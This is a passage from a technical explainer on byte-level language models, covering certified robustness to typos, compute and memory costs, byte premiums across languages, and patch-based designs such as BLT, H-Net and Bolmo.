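Character input makes the calculation manageable because one character edit changes one unit of the network's input. If the network reads bytes, one character edit changes at most four units, so the same argument would need a lead of at most 4L per edit. Nobody has a useful constant for the extra step that a subword tokenizer adds, because one edit can change many tokens and the proof has to cover the worst case.

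Tokenizers are the first of three obstacles that Abad Rocamora and colleagues list. The second is that Transformers have done poorly on classification tasks when reading single characters, though ByT5's results suggest that this is less of a problem than it was. The third is harder to get around, because standard attention has no finite L to multiply. Their own networks also became less accurate, and less often provably safe, as they went from one layer to four. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, presents the same method for small networks in its section on language models, and the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still describes it as a first step.

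*RS-Del* (2023) introduced a different kind of guarantee that does work for Transformers, and *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improved it. The method makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes tokens at random from each, classifies what is left and takes a vote. If it deletes 90% of the tokens, a token the attacker replaced disappears from nine copies in ten, and those copies are the same as without the attack. One replacement can therefore change at most 10% of the votes, and r replacements at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. A class with 95% of the votes keeps its majority after five replacements, because its share is still at least 0.95 − (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 54%.

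Huang and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa, a subword model, and report much larger guarantees than those from the method for small character networks. The program estimates the vote from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and each text needs thousands of passes through the model. More important for misspellings, the guarantee is measured in token edits. In the toy tokenizer described earlier, a single Cyrillic letter in “doctor” caused four token edits, so a guarantee for five might cover only one such character. With a character-level model, the same method would give a guarantee measured in characters.

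*CluCERT* (2025) offers a robustness guarantee for large language models, but it only compares tokens at matching positions, so the guarantee does not cover edits that change the number of tokens, including most typos.

### Byte-level language models under attack

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have an attacker search for the worst edit to a byte-level language model's input. Recent papers on such models, including *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) and *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), test them on noise instead.

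*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing edits chosen by an attacker. Its models write computer programs and read their instructions as bytes. The test scores a seven-billion-parameter model by its worst result on five altered versions of each task. This is stricter than an average, but five versions are very few. If 1% of edits make a model fail, five random edits will include a harmful one only about 5% of the time.

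Charmer could fill this gap with little adaptation, since it needs only a model's scores. TokSuite's fourteen models would be suitable targets because they differ little except in their tokenizers and one of them reads bytes.

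## What longer sequences cost

A byte-level model reads about 4.4 bytes for every token a subword model reads, based on Bolmo's main training run, for which Minixhofer and colleagues report 39.3 billion tokens, or about 173 billion bytes. The ratio varies with the tokenizer. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) measured 4.57 bytes per token on plain English for Llama 3's tokenizer and 6.16 for SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words.

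The extra computation can be much more than 4.4 times, because part of a Transformer's work grows faster than the sequence does.

### The work in one layer

The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Suppose a sequence has n positions and the model keeps a vector of d numbers for each. In every layer, each position gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key sets the attention weight, and the value is the content that the layer then passes on. An appendix to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts the FLOPs for each step:

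| Step | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values | 6nd² |
| Compare every query with every key | 2n²d |
| Add up the values according to the weights | 2n²d |
| Transform each position's result | 2nd² |
| Feed-forward network | 16nd² |
| Total | 24nd² + 4n²d |

The steps with d² treat each position separately, so 4.4 times as many positions need 4.4 times as much work. The steps with n² deal with pairs of positions, and their work grows by 4.4², or about 19 times. For a text of n tokens, the cost of reading it as bytes relative to reading it as tokens is therefore

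ratio = 4.4 × (6d + 4.4n) / (6d + n)

The next table uses d = 4096, a common width for models with about seven billion parameters.

| Tokens | Bytes | Attention's share, tokens | Attention's share, bytes | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 880 | 1% | 3% | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 8,800 | 8% | 26% | 5.5 |
| 8,000 | 35,200 | 25% | 59% | 8.1 |
| 32,000 | 140,800 | 57% | 85% | 12.9 |
| 128,000 | 563,200 | 84% | 96% | 17.0 |

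For a text of about three printed pages (2,000 tokens), one layer needs 0.87 trillion FLOPs to process the text as tokens and 4.8 trillion to process it as bytes. For a text as long as a novella (32,000 tokens), the byte-level model needs about 13 times as much computation as the token-level model. Networks such as Mamba avoid the term that grows with the square of the sequence length, but they still process 4.4 times as many positions when the text is split into bytes.

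These figures assume that the program computes all n² pairs. A text-generating model uses only about half of them, so a program that skips the rest halves the computation for attention. The ratio then falls to about 5.0 for 2,000 tokens and 10.3 for 32,000. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, but this applies to both models and leaves the ratio unchanged.

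### Memory, generation and context

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In a model with 32 layers of width 4096 that uses two bytes per number, each position adds about half a megabyte to the cache. A 32,000-token text needs 17 gigabytes, and the same text as bytes needs 74. Many recent models shrink the cache by sharing keys and values between parts of a layer, but it is still 4.4 times larger for bytes than for tokens.

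Generation also takes 4.4 times as many passes through the layers, about 2,200 instead of 500 for an answer of 500 tokens. With a single user, the time for each pass depends mainly on how fast the chip can load the model's weights, so a pass takes about as long for a byte as for a token. If each pass took 20 milliseconds, the answer would take 10 seconds to generate as tokens and 44 seconds as bytes.

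Finally, a byte-level model fits less text into a context of fixed length. A context of 8,192 positions holds 8,192 tokens in a token-based model, but only 8,192 bytes, or about 1,860 tokens of text, in a byte-level one. A developer can give the byte-level model a longer context, but this takes more computation for attention and more memory.

### What a small vocabulary saves

A subword model has an embedding table and usually needs a second table to turn its final vectors into predictions. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so each table has 525 million parameters at width 4096. Together they would make up about an eighth of an eight-billion-parameter model. With a vocabulary of 256 byte values, the two tables would have only 2.1 million parameters in total at the same width.

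The saving is proportionally larger in small models. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) compared two Transformers, each with 1.28 billion parameters in its layers. The subword model's tables brought its total to 1.81 billion, while the byte-level model's total was still about 1.28 billion.

Replacing the large vocabulary with characters or bytes removes much less of the computation. Looking up a vector in the input table takes almost no computation, however large the table is. The output table takes 2ndV FLOPs for a vocabulary of V entries, because the model computes a score for every entry at every position. With Llama 3's vocabulary and a width of 4096, this is as much as the position-wise work of 2.6 layers. In a model with 32 layers, counting this saving lowers the compute ratio from 5.5 to 5.1 for the 2,000-token text and from 12.9 to 12.4 for the 32,000-token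 text.

A small vocabulary therefore helps most when the model barely fits into memory and the texts are short. It does little to offset the resources that long sequences require.

### What the extra computation buys

Some of the additional work is useful, because the model applies more computation to each word. In 2019, *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*, by Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues, showed that a plain byte-level Transformer could match word-level models of similar size. They measured performance in bits per byte, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gives each byte. Lower is better, and the measure allows comparisons between models that use different kinds of tokens. Their model had 836 million parameters and scored 0.874, the same as a word-level model with a billion. But the benchmark consisted of single sentences, 95% of them under 256 bytes,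 so it barely tested the model on long sequences.

Marathe and colleagues trained their two models on up to a trillion bytes of text. They calculated that the byte-level model used 39.65 billion FLOPs for a token's worth of text, 4.8 times the subword model's 8.18 billion. The subword model was ahead with little computation, but it levelled off sooner and the byte-level model overtook it.

The curves that Marathe and colleagues fitted to the two models' results cross at about 10²¹ FLOPs, when the byte-level model has trained on about 110 billion bytes and the subword model on about 550 billion. The byte-level model therefore learned more from each byte but needed about five times as much computation to process it. If the curves are right, with unlimited further training the subword model would approach 0.957 bits per byte and the byte-level model 0.897.

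This comparison keeps the size of the layers fixed, which suits someone who needs a small model and is willing to train it for a long time. A developer with a fixed budget could instead use the savings from subword tokens to train a larger model. Limisiewicz and colleagues studied this choice with 988 models that group bytes into patches of adjustable length, from one byte to twelve. They approximate the cost of training as

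C ≈ 6 × N × B / T

where N is the number of parameters, B the number of bytes of training text and T the number of bytes per unit. They found that the best ratio of text to parameters was roughly constant, whatever the value of T. At a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, it was about 60 bytes per parameter.

If B is always 60 times N, the best N and B both grow with the square root of T, so going from 4.57 bytes per unit to one divides both by about 2.1. The same money therefore buys a byte-level model with about half as many parameters, trained on about half as much text. Limisiewicz and colleagues also found that the best number of bytes per unit falls as the budget grows, so this disadvantage may be smaller for very large models.

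### The same sentence in different scripts

The ratio of 4.4 is for mostly English text. UTF-8 uses three bytes for each Thai or Hindi letter and one for each English letter, so a byte-level model has to process more bytes for Thai and Hindi text. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (Kim and Jung, 2026) counted the bytes in 1,012 sentences translated into 204 languages. The last column below applies the formula for one layer of width 4096 to a text that is 8,800 bytes long in English.

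| Language | Bytes per sentence | Length relative to English | Cost relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 119 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| English | 131 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Korean | 156 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Arabic | 209 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Russian | 257 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Hindi | 333 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Thai | 361 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Burmese | 460 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| Shan (spoken in Myanmar) | 516 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

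Chinese characters also take three bytes each, but a Chinese sentence needs far fewer characters than an English one. *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) calls the difference in length for the same content a language's byte premium and calculates it for 1,155 languages.

A byte premium also reduces how much text fits into the context. ByT5's training sequences were 1,024 bytes long, which is enough for almost eight of Kim and Jung's English sentences but fewer than three of their Thai ones.

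Subword tokenizers also treat languages unequally, and for some languages they are much worse than bytes. Kim and Jung trained a byte-level BPE tokenizer with 32,000 entries on text in 101 languages. It needed 2.2 times as many tokens for Thai as for English, which is somewhat fairer than bytes. But it needed 10.8 times as many for Tibetan and 11.0 times for Santali, a South Asian language, because it had learned hardly any merges for their scripts. In bytes, Tibetan text is only 3.3 times as long as English, and Santali 2.8 times.

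Switching from this tokenizer to bytes would therefore make Tibetan sequences only 1.29 times as long, but English sequences 4.2 times as long. By Kim and Jung's overall measure of inequality between languages, bytes and the 32,000-entry tokenizer are about equal (0.208 and 0.218, where 0 means that all the languages they compare with English have the same length).

Part of the inequality comes from UTF-8. A three-byte character contains 16 bits of information about which character it is, and the other eight mark where characters begin and end. Kim and Jung therefore encode each of these characters in two bytes, drawn from a separate set of 256 symbols so that a program can tell them apart from ordinary bytes. This shortens the input by 29 to 33% in all 39 languages written mostly in three-byte characters, and lengthens it in none.

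Shorter encodings don't seem to make models worse. In *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*, Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026) trained small models of about 120 million parameters on the same text in different encodings. In Georgian, one pass through the text took 61,913 training steps in UTF-8 and 23,585 with one unit per character, with no clear difference in how well the models predicted text. The results for Tamil were similar. In Chinese and Korean, shorter encodings generally improved the predictions.

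For Georgian, a character-level model looks clearly better than a byte-level one. It needs fewer than half as many steps and only 96 vocabulary entries for the script, and a one-character typo still changes only one unit. The choice is harder for Chinese, for which Jang and colleagues needed 20,902 entries.

### ByT5's speed and design

In the best-known comparison, from 2021, Xue and colleagues found that ByT5 processed about 0.75 times as many training sequences per second as mT5 and needed 1.13 to 1.25 times as many operations per sequence. They put the increase in training time at roughly 33%.

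ByT5 and mT5 both used sequences of 1,024 units, but an mT5 sequence contained about 4.1 times as much text. ByT5 also took about 1.3 times as long to process each sequence, so reading the same amount of text would have taken it about 5.4 times as long.

In use, the speed depended strongly on the task:

| Task | ByT5's time relative to mT5's |
|---|---|
| Turning a written word into its pronunciation | 0.8 to 1.0 |
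| Converting a word from Latin letters to a South Asian script | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| Summarising a news article in one sentence | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another (XNLI) | 6.4 to 9.5 |

The ranges cover five model sizes. XNLI is close to the worst case, because the input is two sentences and the output is a single digit. Its slowdown is larger than sequence length alone would suggest. One reason is that ByT5 has wider layers in place of mT5's large vocabulary tables. Every position passes through every layer, whereas a row in an embedding table requires no computation until its token occurs.

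Both models have an encoder, which reads the whole input at once, and a decoder, which writes the output one unit at a time. In mT5, the two have the same number of layers. Xue and colleagues made ByT5's encoder three times as deep as its decoder, so the large version has 36 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, compared with 24 and 24 in mT5. This moves more of the computation to the encoder, where the hardware can process all positions together. To write 4.1 bytes, the average length of an mT5 token, ByT5's decoder runs about 49 layers in sequence, while mT5's runs 24. With 24 decoder layers, ByT5 would need about 98.

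The deeper encoder also improved the results. Xue and colleagues trained three smaller byte-level models that differed only in how they divided 48 layers of equal width:

| Encoder and decoder layers | XNLI accuracy | TyDiQA (F1) | Summaries (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 and 12 | 78.3% | 87.8 | 12.3 |
| 24 and 24 | 75.4% | 83.0 | 7.1 |
| 12 and 36 | 73.5% | 83.1 | 8.3 |

The deep encoder was best even for writing summaries, where one might expect a deep decoder to help. A deeper encoder helped mT5 much less, raising its summary score by only 0.7 points. Xue and colleagues suspect that a byte-level model needs the extra encoder layers to connect spellings with meanings, which a subword model does with its large embedding table.

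The number of fine-tuning steps also varied by task. With the same number of units in each step, ByT5 needed 1.2 times as many steps as mT5 to reach its best result on XNLI and 4.5 times as many on summarization. On converting words between scripts, where spelling matters most, mT5 needed 2.5 times as many steps as ByT5. Most current text-generating models have no separate encoder, so their designers can't copy ByT5's solution directly and have turned to patches instead.

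### Why byte-level training falls behind

Sequence length may not be the only reason byte-level models learn less from a given amount of computation. A subword tokenizer also gives a model a larger embedding table and marks where meaningful pieces of words begin and end. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, tried to separate these effects by imitating the supposed benefits of subword tokens one at a time in a plain byte-level Transformer with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model for 100,000 steps on English web pages and compared its predictions with those of an unmodified byte-level model.

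| Supposed benefit | How they imitated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More text for the same computation | Merged every four bytes into one position for 50,000 steps | Large gain, which lasted |
| Hints about what comes next | Marked the last byte of each subword token | Large gain, but only while the marks were there |
| Knowledge of where word parts begin | Marked the first byte of each subword token | Gain, part of which remained without the marks |
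| Distances measured in tokens | Gave all bytes of a token the same position number | Some gain, but little without this numbering |
| Larger embedding table | Added 71 million parameters for short byte sequences | Small gain |
| Errors averaged over tokens instead of bytes | Changed the training objective accordingly | Hardly any gain |
| Predicting several bytes at once | Predicted whole subword tokens for 50,000 steps | Worse than the unmodified model |

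To let the model process more text, Gigant and colleagues summed the vectors of four neighbouring bytes and trained the model to predict the first byte of the next group. In 50,000 steps, it processed about 210 billion bytes, while the unmodified model processed 52 billion with the same amount of computation. The method is crude because a sum doesn't preserve the bytes' order, but after the model went back to processing single bytes, it soon overtook the unmodified one and stayed ahead.

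Much of the disadvantage therefore seems to come from how little text a byte-level model can process on a given compute budget. This agrees with the results of Marathe and colleagues, whose byte-level model learned more from each byte but still started behind at equal computation.

The gain from marking where tokens end is harder to interpret, because the marks give information about the text that follows. Minixhofer and colleagues give the example of “Hello Wor!”, in which a tokenizer would typically make “Wor” a token, whereas in “Hello World!” the token is “World”. A mark after the r therefore shows that the next letters are not “ld”. Gigant and colleagues' model was given these marks, but a subword model has to predict where a token ends as part of predicting the token. Some of the improvement thus comes from information that no model would have when writing new text. The gain disappeared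 when Gigant and colleagues removed the marks for testing, probably because the model had come to rely on them.

Marks at the start of a token give no information about the bytes that follow. A model trained with them still predicted better when it was tested without them, so it had apparently learned something useful about how words are built. If a model always needed a tokenizer's marks, typos would again change its input by changing the marks. If it needs them only during training, the finished model can read plain bytes.

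The experiments do not show how much of the gap each effect explains, because Gigant and colleagues compared their models only with a byte-level model, not a subword one. They also tested each effect separately, so some of the gains may overlap. For English at this size, the best-supported explanations are more text per unit of computation and knowledge of token boundaries. The larger embedding table mattered more in a test with 68 million parameters. This is consistent with the design of mT5, the model ByT5 was based on, since the vocabulary takes up 85% of the parameters in the smallest mT5.

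## Designs that lower the cost of reading bytes

A plain byte-level Transformer needs a lot of compute because attention compares every position with every other and every byte passes through every layer. MambaByte reduces this compute by replacing attention with a less demanding operation, but it still processes the full byte sequence. Most newer designs instead group neighbouring bytes into patches, so the largest part of the network runs once per patch.

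### Keeping every byte

MambaByte, the model that Wang and colleagues tested on garbled books, has no attention. Each of its layers keeps a state, a fixed quantity of numbers that summarises the text so far, and updates it after every byte:

hₜ = aₜ · hₜ₋₁ + bₜ · xₜ

yₜ = cₜ · hₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input for byte t, hₜ is the state after that byte, and yₜ is the output. The factors aₜ, bₜ and cₜ depend on xₜ. If aₜ is close to 1 and bₜ is close to 0, the layer ignores the current byte and keeps its state. If aₜ is close to 0, it discards what it had stored.

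Each update takes the same amount of work however much text came before it, so a text twice as long takes twice as much work. The state also replaces the KV cache, which in the earlier example needed 74 gigabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens. But the state has to hold everything the layer may need later, whereas attention can access any earlier byte.

Each byte still passes through every layer. Suppose that, at a width of 4096, comparing pairs of positions takes no compute in a byte-level model and the rest of each layer takes as much per position as before. The model then needs about 4.1 times as many FLOPs as a subword Transformer for a text of 2,000 tokens, 1.9 times as many for 32,000 tokens, and 0.7 times as many for 128,000. The byte-level model therefore needs less compute only for very long texts, and a subword model with the same recurrence would need even less.

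Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection in *Byte Latent Transformer*. They point out that most of the computation in large models is in the feed-forward networks, so reducing the computation in attention mainly helps small models.

Generating text one byte at a time is also slow. Wang and colleagues used a small subword model to draft the next stretch of text. MambaByte checks the draft in a single pass and keeps the part it accepts. This made generation 2.6 times as fast, about the speed of a subword Mamba model, but it reintroduces a tokenizer.

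### From bytes to patches and back

Pagnoni and colleagues' Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), H-Net and Bolmo all have the same basic structure. A model of this kind might process the 16 bytes of “The doctor is in” as follows:

1. **Embedding.** Each byte selects a vector. Since a single letter carries little information, BLT adds further vectors for the last three, four and up to eight bytes. At the r of “doctor”, these include vectors for “tor”, “octor” and “doctor”. As in CANINE, a hash function maps the many possible strings to a table of fixed size.
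2. **Encoder.** A small network adds information about the preceding bytes to each byte's vector.
3. **Boundary predictor.** This part divides the text into patches, here “The ”, “doctor ”, “is ” and “in”.
4. **Pooling.** The model computes one vector for each patch. Bolmo simply takes the vector of the patch's last byte, while BLT uses an attention step that draws on all the bytes in the patch.
5. **Global model.** A large Transformer processes the four patch vectors as it would process four tokens.
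6. **Return to bytes.** The model combines the global model's results with the encoder's vectors, so that there is again one vector for each byte.
7. **Decoder.** A second small network computes the probabilities for the next byte.

Converting the global model's results back into bytes needs care, because its result for “doctor ” depends on all seven bytes of that patch. If the decoder received this result at the d, it could copy the o that it is supposed to predict. The model would then score almost perfectly in training but fail when generating new text, because the rest of the word would not exist yet.

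Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, therefore release a patch's result only at its last byte. All the other bytes in the patch receive the result for the previous patch, and those in the first patch receive a learned placeholder:

| Last byte read | Newest patch result available | Byte to predict |
|---|---|---|
| T | placeholder | h |
| h | placeholder | e |
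| e | placeholder | space |
| space | “The ” | d |
| d | “The ” | o |
| o | “The ” | c |
| … | “The ” | … |
| r | “The ” | space |
| space | “doctor ” | i |

The decoder thus gets a new result just before the first byte of each patch. For the remaining bytes, it has only that result and the bytes since then. These are often enough to predict the next byte; for example, "doct" has few plausible continuations.

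When the model generates text, the small networks run for every byte and the global model runs only when a patch is complete. This saves most of the computation, but only if the model can detect the end of a patch without seeing the bytes after it. Pagnoni and colleagues call this requirement incremental patching. BPE does not meet it, because how it splits the start of a word can depend on the letters that follow.

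### Where to put the boundaries

MEGABYTE, a design from 2023, ends a patch after a fixed number of bytes. With four bytes per patch, the example becomes “The ”, “doct”, “or i” and “s in”. This needs no boundary predictor, and the designer knows in advance how much computation it will take. But if the sentence begins with “A” instead of “The”, the patches are “A do”, “ctor”, “ is ” and “in”, and the global model receives different pieces of the same word. Inserting a letter also moves every later boundary. Pagnoni and colleagues also object that the rule may use as much computation on a run of spaces in a computer program as on a dense formula.

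SpaceByte (2024) starts a new patch after each space. This nearly always keeps words whole, and the decoder gets a fresh result just before the first letter of a word, usually the hardest letter to predict. Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate this with the question “Who composed the Magic Flute?”, where the M of “Mozart” is difficult to predict but the remaining letters are easy once the M is known.

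SpaceByte's rule doesn't let the designer choose the patch length, and its benefits depend on the script. The rule treats a byte as a space unless it is a Latin letter, a digit or a continuation byte (any byte after the first in a multi-byte character). The first byte of every Cyrillic letter therefore counts as a space. Russian text gets about one patch per letter, or one for every two bytes, so the global model has to process far more patches than for English.

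BLT puts boundaries where the next byte is hard to predict. A separate small byte-level model computes the probability of each possible next byte v, and from these the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

The entropy is 2 bits when four bytes are equally likely, but only 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. BLT starts a new patch at any byte whose entropy is above a threshold. Another version of BLT starts one where the entropy rises by more than a set amount from one byte to the next. In “George R.R. Martin”, the G and the first e were above the threshold, so the G became a patch of its own and the e began a second patch containing the rest of the name.

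A higher entropy threshold gives longer patches, so the designer can control how much compute BLT uses. However, the small model that measures entropy must also run whenever BLT does.

H-Net (2025) has no separate model for this. It compares the encoder's vectors for neighbouring bytes, after multiplying them by learned weights, and computes a boundary score:

p = ½ · (1 − cosine similarity)

The cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A similarity of 0.8 gives p = 0.1, and one of −0.6 gives p = 0.8. H-Net starts a new patch when p is at least 0.5, that is, when the vectors are at right angles or further apart. During training, the encoder can learn to produce similar vectors inside a word and very different ones where a new unit begins.

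Such boundaries are hard to learn because each one is either present or absent. A slight change in the weights usually leaves them all where they were, so ordinary training gets no indication of which way to adjust the weights. According to Minixhofer and colleagues, H-Net deals with this by using the boundary scores to smooth the global model's results and, when adjusting the weights, treating each yes-or-no decision as if it were a continuous score. Training can then use errors in predicting the next byte to adjust the boundaries.

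The same procedure can group patches into larger patches. *From Tokens to Bytes I*, published in October 2026 by Cartesia, the company that develops H-Net, gives an example from a two-stage model. The first stage divides “The end of tokens” into its four words, and the second groups them into “The end of” and “tokens”.

### What longer patches save

The table uses the FLOP formula from the previous section to estimate how much computation patches can save on a text of 8,800 bytes, or 2,000 tokens. The hypothetical model has 32 large layers of width 4096. Its patch-based versions also have four small-network layers of the same width, which process every byte but do not compare all pairs of bytes. The figures are in trillions of FLOPs and exclude the vocabulary tables.

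| Model | Positions in the large layers | Large layers | Small networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | 2,000 | 27.9 | none | 27.9 |
| Plain bytes | 8,800 | 154.0 | none | 154.0 |
| Patches of 4.4 bytes | 2,000 | 27.9 | 14.2 | 42.0 |
| Patches of 8.8 bytes | 1,000 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 27.6 |

With patches as long as an average token, the model needs 73% fewer FLOPs than a plain byte-level model but 51% more than a subword model. Its large layers process as many units as the subword model's do, and it also has to run the small networks. To match the subword model's FLOPs, its patches would need to be about twice as long as tokens. Lengthening them further reduces FLOPs by less and less, because the small networks always have to process 8,800 bytes.

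A subword model could also use longer units, but it would need a much larger vocabulary. According to Pagnoni and colleagues, Llama 2's tokens average 3.7 bytes and Llama 3's average 4.4, and this modest increase required an embedding table four times as large. Patches have no fixed vocabulary, so a model can use longer ones without enlarging its embedding table.

Pagnoni and colleagues trained BLT models with up to eight billion parameters on up to four trillion bytes. With the same number of training FLOPs, BLT matched Llama 3. It could also use up to 50% fewer FLOPs at inference, with slightly lower scores. Developers can also use the saved FLOPs to run a larger global model. As training continued, these larger models, with patches of six or eight bytes, overtook subword models that used the same number of FLOPs at inference.

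Training models with equal FLOPs allows a fair comparison of designs, but a byte-level model that does well in such a comparison may still trail the best subword models available. In tests by Minixhofer and colleagues, BLT 7B scored 49.0% on multiple-choice questions in science and technology, compared with 66.3% for Olmo 3 7B, a newer subword model. BLT 7B has 10.55 billion parameters when counting the large hash table in its embedding step, which adds little computation but takes up memory.

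Byte-level models have remained rare despite good results in research papers. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect this is because researchers typically train a byte-level and a subword model from scratch and compare the two, while developers of leading subword models keep improving their data and training methods. Keeping up with them would take a large investment.

### Converting a finished model: Bolmo

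Byteification avoids much of that investment by reusing a trained subword model. Minixhofer and colleagues released Bolmo in December 2025, and according to LMU Munich, *Nature* published the study in October 2026. Bolmo 7B started from Olmo 3 7B and kept its Transformer layers as the global model. An encoder with one recurrent layer prepares the input to those Transformer layers, and a decoder with four recurrent layers turns their output into bytes.

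Bolmo also reuses Olmo 3's embedding table. It adds the vector for the longest token ending at each byte to that byte's own vector. This needs hardly any computation and allows the encoder to be very small. Bolmo 7B has about 330 million more parameters than Olmo 3 7B.

The old layers work well only if the patches resemble the tokens those layers were trained on. This is difficult with words such as “flowerbed”, which a tokenizer might split into “flower” and “bed”. A boundary predictor that has read only as far as the r can't determine whether the word is “flowerbed”, “flowers” or just “flower”. If it also reads the b before ending the patch, the patch becomes “flowerb”, which doesn't correspond to any sensible token.

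Bolmo's boundary predictor therefore uses one byte of lookahead. This works when Bolmo reads a prompt, but when it generates text, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so the decoder predicts each byte together with whether a boundary follows it. It chooses from 512 options instead of 256, because each byte value appears once with a boundary after it and once without.

Because Bolmo looks ahead when it places boundaries, it can't learn them in the same way as H-Net. If the decoder received a precise score that depended on the next byte, the model could learn to encode that byte in the score. A 16-bit score has more than enough possible values to distinguish all 256 bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore trained the boundary predictor to imitate Olmo 3's tokenizer. Bolmo reads every letter, but a typo may still change its patches much as it would change Olmo 3's tokens.

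The conversion has two stages. In the first, the global model stays frozen while the new parts learn to imitate what they replace, using 9.8 billion tokens of text:

- The boundary predictor learns to end patches where the tokenizer ends tokens. It soon agrees with the tokenizer at more than 99% of bytes.
- The encoder learns to produce patch vectors that have the same effect as the old token embeddings. The training objective compares the two after they have passed through the first four layers of the global model, which worked much better than comparing them directly.
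- The decoder learns to give each patch the probability that Olmo 3 gives the corresponding token. For “doctor”, the probabilities of d, then o, and so on up to an r followed by a boundary should multiply to Olmo 3's probability for the whole token.

In the second stage, all parts train together on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. This lets the global model adapt to its new input and learn to use information about individual letters. The first stage isn't strictly necessary. A model trained without it, using about the same computation, made somewhat worse predictions, but the gap narrowed as training went on.

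The table compares the results with those of Olmo 3 and BLT. Scores are percentages.

| Type of task | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B | BLT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 | 15.7 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 66.3 | 65.5 | 49.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 | 56.6 |
| Other question answering and text completion | 72.4 | 70.9 | 68.4 |

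Bolmo comes within two points of Olmo 3 in three of the groups and does better in programming. It also does better in spelling tasks, for which it had special training data. Its loss of 6.4 points in mathematics is more serious. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the additional training itself, because further training on the same data also lowered Olmo 3's scores. If they are right, better training data or gentler training might avoid part of the loss.

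Bolmo's lead in programming depends on how many attempts the models get at each task. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Bolmo solved 74.7% with sixteen attempts at each task, compared with 71.1% for Olmo 3. With a single attempt, Bolmo solved 40.6% and Olmo 3 solved 49.0%. Bolmo's answers were more varied, which is useful if a program can test all of them, but Olmo 3 is the better choice for someone who takes the first answer.

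A converted model can also inherit later improvements to the original. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 with extra training in following instructions, calculated how its weights differed from the base model's, and added the differences to Bolmo's global model. Without further training, Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the 66.9% scored by the instruction-trained Olmo 3.

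### Speed on real hardware

Minixhofer and colleagues measured how fast the two models ran on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor, with one user at a time:

| Task | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text | about 150 bytes per second | about 125 bytes per second |
| Reading a prompt of 72,000 bytes | about 0.8 seconds | about 1 second |

An answer of 1,000 tokens, or 4,400 bytes, would take Olmo 3 about 29 seconds and Bolmo about 35. This slowdown is much smaller than the factor of 4.4 for a plain byte-level model. Bolmo becomes faster than Olmo 3 only when its patches average about 6.6 bytes, 50% longer than the tokens they are normally modelled on.

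A developer can make the patches longer by removing some of the boundaries that the boundary predictor learns to imitate. Minixhofer and colleagues tested several rules for choosing which tokens to merge, using the one-billion-parameter version of Bolmo. Merging the most frequent pairs, as in BPE, worked better than merging where entropy was low. This may be because BPE merges produced fewer distinct patches and so stayed closer to what the global model had already learned.

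Accuracy fell gradually as the patches grew. For comparison, the researchers gave the subword model a larger vocabulary with longer tokens. This helped at first, but somewhere between 200,000 and 400,000 entries, computing a score for every entry began to take more time than the longer tokens saved. Beyond that point, byte-level models offered the better combination of speed and accuracy. Bolmo can therefore be faster than a subword model, but the version that comes closest to Olmo 3's scores is not.

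Minixhofer and colleagues argue that FLOPs are a poor guide to such differences. Across the several kinds of recurrent layers they tried for the small networks, FLOPs per byte explained only about two thirds of the variation in speed. The kind they chose, mLSTM, generated text considerably faster than two alternatives with the same number of FLOPs. One reason is that FLOPs don't measure the time a chip spends loading weights from memory.

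In the calculation for patches of 4.4 bytes, the patch-based model used 51% more FLOPs than the subword model, but Bolmo, which has a similar structure, took only about 20 to 25% longer than Olmo 3.

FLOP counts also depend on the formula, and some formulas treat looking up a row in the embedding table as a large multiplication. Minixhofer and colleagues calculate that H-Net's original comparison therefore overstated the subword model's computation by up to about 25%. An H-Net with the same nominal FLOP budget could then do more actual computation than the subword model.

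The measured times are for one user, while a commercial service processes many requests together. Patches make processing requests together harder, because the same number of patches can represent different numbers of bytes in different texts. Minixhofer and colleagues say that efficient methods for handling many users still need work, so the figures are more relevant to a model on someone's own computer than to a large online service.

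### Other ways to learn from a subword model

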